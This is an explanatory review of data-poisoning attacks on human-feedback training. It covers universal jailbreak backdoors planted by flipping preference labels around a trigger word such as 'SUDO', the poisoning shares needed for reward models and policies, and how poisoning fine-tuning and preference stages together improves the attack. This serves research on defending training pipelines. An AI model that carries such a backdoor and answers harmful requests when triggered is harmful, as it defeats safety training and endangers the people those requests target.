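# Poisoned human feedback in language-model training: the effect of model size and annotation quality

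## How human feedback trains a model, and where an attacker can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They largely trust those judgements, so someone who supplies false ones can try to plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that this can work. After they corrupted part of the training data, adding one secret word to a request was enough to get harmful answers from a model that otherwise refused. They used fairly small models and data of uneven quality, so it is not obvious how their results apply to larger models and better data.

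### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from doing what a user asks. The steps they used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models to follow instructions became standard.

Training with human feedback begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting model can hold a conversation, but its answers are still unreliable.

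The next step is to collect comparisons. A comparison, or preference pair, is one prompt with two answers, one of them marked as preferred. The annotator who marks it can be a crowdworker, an expert, a user, or another AI model. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. The worker picked one and continued the conversation from there, so the same person wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

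According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers typically buy comparisons from specialist vendors in weekly batches, and some products also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI labels goes into the latest models.

People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict what they would prefer. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

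$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the annotator preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the reward model scores a refusal 2.0 and a set of instructions 0.5 (invented figures). The gap of 1.5 implies about an 82% chance that an annotator prefers the refusal. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the model little. If the label is flipped, so that the instructions count as the preferred answer, the gap becomes −1.5, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 18%, and the loss rises to 1.70. The correction grows with the error in the predicted probability, so the flipped label pushes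 on the score gap about four and a half times as hard as the original label, in the opposite direction.

In the last stage the model that writes the answers, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far the policy can move in a single update. The objective is

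$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_ref, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and β scales the penalty. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the SFT model gave an answer 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 50% of the time, then with β at 0.1 the penalty on that answer is about 0.39 points of reward.

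The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it trained on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the penalty grows without limit as the policy moves towards answers to which the starting model gives almost no probability, and that this blocks some of the more degenerate ways of collecting reward. The penalty's effect in practice varies. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left the penalty out, and Lambert reports that many developers who train models for step-by-step reasoning switch it off. The penalty matters to an attacker because it applies to planted behaviour just as it does to any other departure from the starting model.

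Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly.

Developers rarely run this process just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how teams using RLHF in production keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues were already retraining their reward models about once a week. An attacker who stays on the annotation team can therefore try to poison the data more than once, which also gives other people more chances to notice.

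### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change how the trained model behaves. The simplest form in RLHF is the label flip, in which an attacker marks the worse answer in a comparison as the preferred one. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Rando and Tramèr used the trigger "SUDO", after the Unix command that lets a user act as administrator.

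Without a trigger, thousands of honest labels mostly outweigh a few flipped ones on similar prompts, because the reward model cannot fit both. But if every flipped comparison contains the same odd word, the reward model can fit both by scoring responses differently when that word appears. In the burglary example, suppose it scores the refusal 2.0 and the instructions 0.5 on ordinary prompts, and swaps the two scores when the prompt contains the word. Its loss is then 0.20 on both the honest and the flipped comparison. Ordinary training pushes the reward model towards this solution, and a test without the trigger does not reveal it.

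Three numbers describe the size and outcome of an attack. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The poisoning share is the percentage of the dataset that is poisoned, so 500 poisoned comparisons are 1% of a set of 50,000 and 0.1% of a set of 500,000. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless it is compared with the same rate on prompts without the trigger, because a model that complied with every request would reach 100% even with no backdoor.

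Experiments use different denominators when they report the share of poisoned data, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data. Only 4,500 of the 24,500 examples were refusals, so they poisoned 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set.

A backdoor differs from a jailbreak prompt, which is wording that gets a finished model past its refusals. The user of a jailbreak prompt searches for a weakness the model happens to have, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a trigger in advance and corrupts the training so that the model responds to it. A universal jailbreak backdoor, the kind Rando and Tramèr studied, has the same effect as a jailbreak prompt that works on every request, but the attacker doesn't have to search for it.

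Annotators often disagree even when nobody is attacking the data. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is error and some is real difference of opinion. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes adversarial poisoning from honest noise, which comes from hard questions, scarce experts and systematic differences between annotators. Honest mistakes can lean in one direction and can harm a model, but nobody has coordinated them around a secret trigger word.

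Reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates and produces more of them, also happens without an attacker. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to training too hard on the harmlessness score. A backdoor depends on the same weakness, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, but an attacker chooses which answers the reward model overrates.

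### What a malicious annotator controls

An attacker could enter this pipeline at several points, including the example answers used for SFT. In Rando and Tramèr's threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do), the attacker is one of the annotators who supply comparisons in a setup like Anthropic's. This annotator writes prompts, so they can ask for something harmful and add the trigger at the end. They also compare the two answers, so they can label the more harmful one as better.

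During collection, a model writes both candidate answers, so if both are refusals, the attacker has nothing useful to mark. The attacker has no part in policy training. The policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attack depends on the corrupted scoring carrying over to those answers. Poisoning SFT data is easier because the attacker can write the exact answer they want the model to imitate.

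The threat model also assumes that the attacker's prompts are reused in policy training, so that the policy encounters the trigger and is rewarded for harmful answers to it. This was partly true at Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 prompts from their comparison data but added 369,000 written by a language model, so only about a quarter were human-written. It was not true of InstructGPT, because OpenAI drew its 31,000 policy-training prompts only from what customers had typed into its system. Those prompts had no human labels, and OpenAI capped them at 200 per user. A dishonest contractor at OpenAI could have corrupted the reward model but could not have placed a trigger in the policy-training prompts.

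A single crowdworker may be able to corrupt enough labels to matter. In Anthropic's early data collection, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The team judged these workers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with other people's. It discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the rest equally, honest or not. Harmful content would not have exposed an attacker either, because the harmlessness task required workers to provoke the model into harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr assume no checks for adversarial labels, which fits that setup but may fit a modern vendor contract, with its detailed instructions and calibration rounds, less well. Feedback collected automatically from millions of chat users could be easier to corrupt than either.

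### The open question

Rando and Tramèr tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that a backdoor reached the policy only when the share of poisoned data was so high that they thought the attack would likely be impractical. They called for tests on larger, state-of-the-art models with higher-quality data.

Model size could mean the size of the reward model, which has to learn the link between the trigger and the reversed preference, or of the policy, which has to learn that harmful answers now earn reward. A developer can enlarge one without the other, and OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The effect of the poison could depend on the share of comparisons that are corrupted or on their number. If the share matters, an attacker must corrupt more comparisons in a bigger dataset, but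 if the number matters, a fixed number stays dangerous however much honest data surrounds it.

The effect of annotation quality (how accurate, consistent and well checked the labels are) is the hardest of these to predict. Better checking should catch some flipped labels before training starts. But Rando and Tramèr suspected that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to cope with so much honest disagreement. If they are right, it is unclear how much resistance would remain once the honest labels agreed.

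## The 2023 experiment that raised the question

Rando and Tramèr, who presented their attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, set out to create a universal jailbreak backdoor. It had to work on any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the poisoned data. Earlier backdoor attacks on language models had narrower aims, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen target.

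### Building the poisoned dataset

Paying crowdworkers for new comparisons would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr used the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had already released. When Bai and colleagues collected these, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the dataset records the other reply as preferred. The conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so many prompts contain earlier turns in which the assistant complied with a harmful request.

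To imitate a malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr took a random subset of these comparisons, added "SUDO" to the end of each prompt, and flipped the labels. They made versions of the dataset with between 0.5% (212) and 10% (4,253) of the comparisons poisoned. One passage of the paper misprints the lowest share as 0.05%.

The researchers ran the whole pipeline on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Llama 2, a family of openly available models from Meta. They fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers in both halves of Anthropic's data. For simplicity, they left the poisoned examples in at this stage, though they report that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. They then turned copies of the fine-tuned models into reward models by adding a final layer that outputs a score. From this point on, they used only the harmlessness data.

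With y_w and y_l as the honest annotator's preferred and rejected answers, and t as the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x + t, y_w) < r(x + t, y_l)$$

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden and the second makes it work.

### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons held out of training, once in their original form and once with the trigger added to every prompt. They counted the model as correct when it gave the higher score to the answer the honest annotator had preferred. The table shows the results, with the counts in the middle rows calculated from the percentages.

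| Poisoning share | Flipped comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
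| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed at any level of poisoning, so a developer running the usual tests would not notice the poisoning. Honest annotators disagree a great deal about this data, which helps explain why accuracy was only 73%. Rando and Tramèr consider that figure on par with the best published results.

With the trigger, 212 flipped comparisons pushed accuracy below 50%, so the reward models scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. If a reward model ranks about 74% of ordinary pairs correctly and the trigger reverses every ranking, its accuracy on triggered pairs will be about 26%. The 7B model was already close to that limit at 5% poisoning, which helps explain why doubling the poisoning to 10% made so little difference.

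Accuracy measures only which of the two answers scored higher. Rando and Tramèr also looked at the size of the gap, because PPO trains the policy on the scores themselves. In unpoisoned reward models, the gap was much the same with and without the trigger. As the share of poison rose, the pairs in which the safe answer had outscored the harmful one by the most became those in which the harmful answer led by the most. More poison therefore reversed more rankings and widened the score gaps in the reversed ones.

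Rando and Tramèr tested two ways an attacker could try to use less poison by choosing the examples carefully. In one, the attacker flipped only the comparisons where the two answers differed most in harmfulness, as judged by a clean reward model. In the other, the attacker flipped only conversations about murder. At a share of 0.5%, both methods were less effective than random selection, with the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs at 49.1% and 54.4%, against 42.5% for random poisoning. At 3%, both were more effective, with accuracy at 29.0% and 30.2%, against 38.2%. Rando and Tramèr concluded that careful selection performs about as well as random selection at this stage.

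The choice of trigger also mattered little. The researchers tried six other strings, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a nonsense word with digits, and the results followed similar trends.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then trained 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned reward models with PPO. To save money, they used only 7B reward models for this step. Most runs lasted one epoch, or one pass through the training prompts. They tested the policies on 224 prompts from the test set, with and without the trigger, and used an unpoisoned 7B reward model to score the answers. A low score meant a harmful answer. They confirmed that adding "SUDO" to a prompt had no effect on models trained on clean data.

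The backdoor did not appear in either policy at a poisoning share of 4%. It appeared in both at 5% and became stronger at 10%. Backdooring the policies therefore took about ten times as many flipped comparisons as pushing the reward model's accuracy below 50%.

The change between 4% and 5% is odd because the reward model's accuracy barely changed over the same range. The 7B reward model scored the harmful answer higher in about 70% of triggered pairs at 4% and about 72% at 5%. Something other than this accuracy must determine when PPO passes the backdoor on to the policy. The larger score gaps and the larger number of triggered prompts in the policy's training may each have contributed.

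Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, but Anthropic's busiest workers supplied an average of 4% each. If their share of the harmlessness data was similar, two average workers from this group, or one of the most productive, could have reached 5%. They would have had to poison nearly everything they submitted, which would make the attack easier to spot if anyone compared the workers' submissions.

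Rando and Tramèr then tried to make the attack work with less poison, using 7B models and a poisoning share of 3%, which had failed in the standard setup. Training for two epochs instead of one produced the backdoor, although it was weaker than at 5%. Over the two epochs, the policy was trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times in one epoch at 5%. They took this as a sign that the poisoning share matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts used to train the policy, but the comparison is imperfect because the second epoch repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones.

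An attack limited to one topic also worked with 3% of the comparisons poisoned. When all the poisoned comparisons were about murder, the trigger produced harmful answers on that topic but had little effect on others. This attack needs less poisoned data but lacks the universality that made the original one dangerous.

Rando and Tramèr suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering, which could limit the backdoor's spread. They trained a reward model and a policy on helpfulness and harmlessness together, again with 3% poison, but the backdoor spread no better than before.

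Rando and Tramèr also tested whether the attack needed reinforcement learning. They trained 7B models using only SFT, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and the trigger did not carry over to new prompts and topics. This is surprising because earlier attacks on SFT had succeeded with only about 100 poisoned examples, though those attacks planted narrower behaviours. Rando and Tramèr argue that imitation teaches a model particular answers, while reinforcement learning generalizes from the reward model's scores and so spreads the backdoor to requests the attacker never wrote. Their SFT test reused the rejected answers in Anthropic's data, so it did not cover an attacker who writes better examples from scratch.

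### What the scores miss

Rando and Tramèr used a reward model to measure how harmful the answers were, and did not report an attack success rate based on human judgments. This makes some of their results look more clear-cut than they are.

They found that average scores on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same as poisoning increased, and concluded that the attack would be hard to detect. But in the sample conversations they published, both policies trained with 10% poison often replied to harmful prompts without the trigger with only an ellipsis. A reward model that judges harmlessness can give such a reply a good score, but a developer who read a few of them would see that the model was broken. At 5% poison, the replies without the trigger were mostly short refusals, so the backdoor was better hidden.

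Scores can overstate the damage as well. Some triggered answers agreed to a harmful request in a word or two but gave no help with it, and others were long and repetitive. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge these problems, and add that a 7B model has too little knowledge to be of much use to a criminal. The difference between agreeing to a request and fulfilling it would matter far more for a more capable model.

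The unpoisoned policies weren't good assistants either. They often responded to harmful requests with a confused apology. Bai and colleagues had described a likely reason in 2022. Their workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful refusals, and a blunt refusal was enough to earn a high score. Rando and Tramèr had to add degenerate answers, marked as rejected, to the reward model's training data and adjust the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They called RLHF a brittle process that might benefit from larger models and higher-quality data. Their 5% threshold therefore comes from a pipeline that barely worked, and a better one could be easier or harder to poison.

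### Does model size matter?

Rando and Tramèr saw no clear sign that size affects the vulnerability of reward models, and said that larger models would have to be tested. They were firmer about policies, concluding that robustness does not depend on model size. In their summary for a wider audience, they wrote more tentatively that the 5% threshold "does not seem to depend on the model size".

The softer wording is closer to what they found, because they compared only two model sizes, the larger less than twice the size of the smaller. Bai and colleagues trained seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the largest about 4,000 times the size of the smallest, and found that some effects reversed as size increased. RLHF made their small models worse at standard language tasks but made their largest ones better in some tests. They warned that alignment research on small models could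 lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

The shares that Rando and Tramèr tested are also too far apart to reveal a modest effect of size. Both policies were safe at 4% and compromised at 5%, so each threshold lay somewhere in between, perhaps at 4.1% for one and 4.9% for the other. As an illustration, if the threshold changed by the same proportion every time the model grew by the same factor, a fall from 5% to 4% between 7 and 13 billion parameters would put it at about 2% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 1% for one with 700 billion. A rise from 4% to 5% would put it at about 9% and 21%. The 2023 results are consistent with either trend, and also with size having no effect.

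Rando and Tramèr also didn't vary the size of the reward model in the full pipeline. They varied the size of the policy, but every reward model in the PPO runs had 7 billion parameters. Their separate tests of reward models suggest that reward model size could matter. At 3% poisoning, the 13B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs had already dropped to 29.5%, while the 7B model's was still 38.2%. This is the largest difference between the two sizes in the results, and it is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples, since 2,200 comparisons give a standard error of about one percentage point.

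The difference at 3% could still be an accident of training. Rando and Tramèr report a single accuracy for each combination of size and share, and they don't indicate how much it would vary if they retrained the reward model. At 0.5% the larger model was slightly less affected than the smaller one, and its accuracy rose a little between 3% and 4%, when more poison should have lowered it. But if the difference at 3% is real, a larger reward model learns the trigger from less data, and a policy trained against it might have acquired the backdoor below 5%, which Rando and Tramèr did not test.

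*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find hidden triggers, organized by the researchers who created the original setup. They again used 7B Llama 2 models, and poisoned 25% of the data to ensure strong backdoors. The five models they built had average scores between 1.9 and 3.3 on ordinary prompts and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the right trigger. Random strings also lowered the scores, though by much less, so the backdoors were not perfectly specific to their triggers. One of the 12 entries identified a trigger exactly. The two best teams relied on comparing the five models' internal representations of words, which a developer with only one suspicious model could not do. The contest shows how strong these backdoors can become when a large share of the data is poisoned, but it provides no evidence about the 5% threshold or larger models.

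*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on hidden backdoors, still cites the figure of about 5% mislabelled data needed to attack models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a newer attack on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but for comparison runs the 2023 attack on a 7B Llama 2 model, because the published code and models are for that model. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, changed the training method instead, applying the attack to DPO and three related methods. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on 10% poisoned data learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

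*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that size is irrelevant. It reports that backdoors planted in pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, became more effective as model size increased, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Pretraining works differently from RLHF, so this does not directly contradict the 2023 finding.

### The conditions behind the 5% threshold

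Rando and Tramèr listed several conditions their attack depended on, the first being that nobody checks the labels. A second annotator looking at the same comparison might notice that the preferred answer was the dangerous one. The experiment could not address how many flipped labels such a check would catch or whether training could tolerate the rest.

The attacker also writes the prompt and ranks the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggested in a footnote that giving these jobs to different people would make the process more robust. The attack requires inserting a trigger into the prompt and flipping the label, so it would then need two people working together or one person with access to both tasks. This simple change would count as better annotation even if individual labels were as noisy as before.

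The attack also relies on reusing the annotators' prompts in policy training, where Anthropic mixed them with prompts written by a model. The 2,130 triggered prompts that made up 5% of the harmlessness data would have been about 0.4% of Anthropic's 506,000 policy-training prompts. Anthropic also trained its reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the same 2,130 comparisons would have been about 1.5% of the combined set of 140,000. An attack is more likely to work despite this dilution if its success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

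Finally, the answers in the comparisons came almost entirely from Anthropic's 52B models, not from the models under attack. A real attacker could try different prompts on the target model until it produced one harmful answer and one safe one, but Rando and Tramèr could not simulate this. The mismatch may also have affected PPO. Bai and colleagues noted that answers from small models tend to look unlike the ones their reward models had trained on, and they found small policies harder to train stably. Some of the resistance that Rando and Tramèr saw in their policies may therefore have come from this combination of models and data rather than from PPO itself.

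## Why a poisoned reward model may not produce a poisoned policy

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them, so even badly corrupted scores can affect the policy only through answers that the policy itself produces. This may explain much of why Rando and Tramèr could corrupt their reward models by poisoning 0.5% of the data but needed to poison 5% to corrupt the policy.

### What has to happen during training

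The reward model first has to learn from the flipped comparisons to score a harmful answer above a refusal whenever the trigger appears. During PPO, the policy receives triggered prompts and writes its own answers. Some of those answers have to be harmful, or the corrupted scores can't reinforce harmful behaviour. The rewards for harmful answers then have to outweigh both the penalty for drifting from the starting model and what the policy learns from ordinary prompts, where the same reward model still scores refusals above harmful answers.

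Exploration is the policy's search for rewarded behaviour. Rando and Tramèr mention it as one reason why more poison helps the attack. A larger share of poisoned data puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the policy more chances to discover a harmful answer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the starting policy matters. If an attacker poisons 5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, PPO includes 2,127 triggered prompts. Suppose the policy answers each prompt once. With the same reward model, a policy that starts out giving harmful answers 10% of the time would produce about 213 harmful answers to reward, while one that starts at 0.1% would produce about 2, and roughly one training run in eight would produce none.

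The drift penalty also makes rare behaviour harder to reinforce, though less severely. Under the PPO objective given earlier, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is also the formula that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Suppose that, with the trigger present, every harmful answer scores Δ points more than every safe one, and that the starting policy writes a harmful answer with probability p₀. The best policy then writes one with probability p, where

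$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The table applies this to three starting rates, with β at 0.1.

| Harmful answers at the start | Expected number among 2,127 | Score gap needed to make half the answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 213 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 21 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.69 |

If harmful answers become a hundred times rarer, there are a hundred times fewer of them to reward, but the score gap needed only triples. A gap of 0.69 is modest: it corresponds to a prediction that annotators will prefer the harmful answer about two times in three. In this simple model, a short training run is more likely to fail to poison the policy because the policy rarely produces harmful answers than because the penalty is too high.

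Real training differs from the example in ways that could make a poisoned policy more or less likely. Some answers fall between refusal and full compliance, so a policy could earn slightly more for a vague reply than for a refusal, and move towards full compliance in small steps. But at least nine in ten prompts in these experiments have no trigger, and the policy is rewarded for refusing them. If it learns to refuse everything before it learns that the trigger matters, harmful answers to triggered prompts become even rarer as training goes on.

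Each rewarded harmful answer also makes the next one more likely. This could create a sharp threshold between runs in which harmful answers become common and runs that end before they do. Two odd results from 2023 would fit this explanation. The backdoor appeared between 4% and 5% poison although the reward model's accuracy had barely changed, and a second pass through the same prompts was enough to produce it at 3%. Rando and Tramèr did not measure how often their policies wrote harmful answers during training, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

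If the argument is right, a starting model with thorough refusal training should be harder to backdoor by poisoning only the reward model. But the protection depends on how the starting model behaves when the trigger is present, which an ordinary safety test doesn't measure. Someone who can add a few examples to the SFT data could produce a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests but still complies with those that contain the trigger.

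### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson and colleagues tested that possibility on Llama-3 8B and on the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." They added it to some of the harmful requests in the SFT data and replaced the refusals that followed with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

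They then trained these models with DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, adding the trigger to some prompts and flipping the labels for those prompts. They tested each model on 250 held-out harmful requests and inspected the responses. A response that agreed to help counted as a success for the attacker even if it contained no help, so they also scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model.

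Training on clean comparisons almost entirely removed the SFT backdoor. After clean DPO, the attack success rate was 0% even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusals. Clean PPO brought the rate close to zero in every model tested.

When the comparisons were poisoned as well, DPO gave the following results on Qwen3 1.7B. The counts assume all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons were used.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
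|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | about 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | about 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |

The percentages for the two stages have different denominators, but Sanderson and colleagues treat them as a common budget. On that basis, splitting 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all on DPO, with a success rate of 100% compared with 92.8%, and it reaches a high success rate earlier in training. Because the denominators differ, the split attack also used about 190 fewer poisoned examples, so it was even more efficient than the equal percentages suggest. Similarly, the combination of 2% and 0.5%, which they describe as a greater total budget, used the fewest poisoned examples of the three successful attacks that poisoned less than 2% of the comparisons.

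DPO doesn't rely on exploration, because each flipped comparison supplies the worse answer even if the policy would never have written it. Poisoned SFT data still helps the attack, presumably because the policy starts closer to the behaviour the flipped comparisons reinforce.

PPO produced a different pattern. Flipping 5% of the comparisons while leaving the SFT data clean had almost no effect on the policy. When 2% of the refusals in the SFT data were also poisoned, the attack largely succeeded on the three larger models. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, was enough for the triggered answers to score clearly worse than the others. The exploration argument predicts this, because the SFT examples supply the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model then rewards. After SFT with 2% poison, the policy already complied with most triggered requests, so the corrupted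 scores only had to keep PPO from removing that behavior.

One chart in the paper makes it unclear which model this applies to. The chart gives the success rate for each combination of SFT and reward-model poison, and its caption names Qwen3 1.7B. It shows a high success rate when a small amount of SFT poison is combined with reward-model poison. But Sanderson and colleagues describe Qwen3 1.7B as entirely resistant to the PPO attack, and a separate chart shows no effect on that model even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The caption must therefore be wrong about the PPO results. Those results match the pattern reported elsewhere in the paper for Llama-3 8B, although Sanderson and colleagues never say which model produced them.

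The mistake matters because the success rates for poisoning the reward model alone come from the same chart. If those rates came from a model on which every PPO attack failed, they wouldn't show whether an attack also needs poisoned SFT data. A separate set of scores, clearly labelled as Llama-3 8B, also shows an effect only when both stages are poisoned. There is therefore good evidence that poisoning the reward model alone fails for one 8-billion-parameter model, but the paper doesn't clearly show the same test on the others.

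The resistance of Qwen3 1.7B is harder to explain. Sanderson and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity, but the model learned the backdoor under DPO, so its policy is large enough to hold one. They appear to have built each reward model from the same base model as its policy, so both would have shrunk together. The smallest reward model may have been too weak to learn the trigger, or PPO may have failed to transfer it to the policy, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

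### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, because the backdoor survives if the next stage is poisoned too. Most of their experiments don't test this, because they compare clean and poisoned training from the same starting model. In the successful attacks, nothing had deactivated the backdoor beforehand.

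Their three-stage experiments come closer. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO against a reward model with 5% of its comparisons poisoned. When the SFT data was poisoned but the DPO data was clean, the DPO stage suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't bring it back. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor lasted through PPO. This suggests that clean DPO made harmful answers to triggered prompts too rare for PPO to find again, whether or not some trace of the backdoor remained in the model. It also gives developers a reason to put a trusted preference stage between two less trusted ones.

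The two attacks also have to share a trigger to help each other much. In another experiment on Llama-3 8B, Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who were unaware of each other and chose different triggers. With 1% poison in each of SFT and DPO, the average score fell from 1.14 without a trigger to −5.23 with the DPO trigger, but only to 0.44 with the SFT trigger. With PPO and 3% reward-model poison, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none. Their threat model has several attackers working on separate stages, but in the PPO case those attackers would have to coordinate or be the same person.

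Clean reinforcement learning can be expected to weaken a backdoor only if its reward bears on the planted behaviour. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by poisoning 5% of its SFT data, then trained the agent further on 200 clean retail tasks. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and rewarded the agent only for completing the task. After three passes, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could misbehave and still finish the task, so the reward never discouraged the backdoor. Training on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, by contrast, directly rewards a model for avoiding harmful answers, and the effect apparently extended to triggered requests when the trigger sounded natural.

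### The conflict over clean fine-tuning data

Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in their SFT data during the main experiments, so their 5% threshold comes from poisoning both the SFT data and the comparisons. That agrees with Sanderson and colleagues, who also succeeded with 5% of the comparisons poisoned when the SFT data contained some poisoned examples. The two papers disagree about Rando and Tramèr's 2023 claim that the attack also works with clean SFT data. That claim appears in a footnote without numbers, so it is unclear how much poisoned data the attack needed in that case or how strong the backdoor was.

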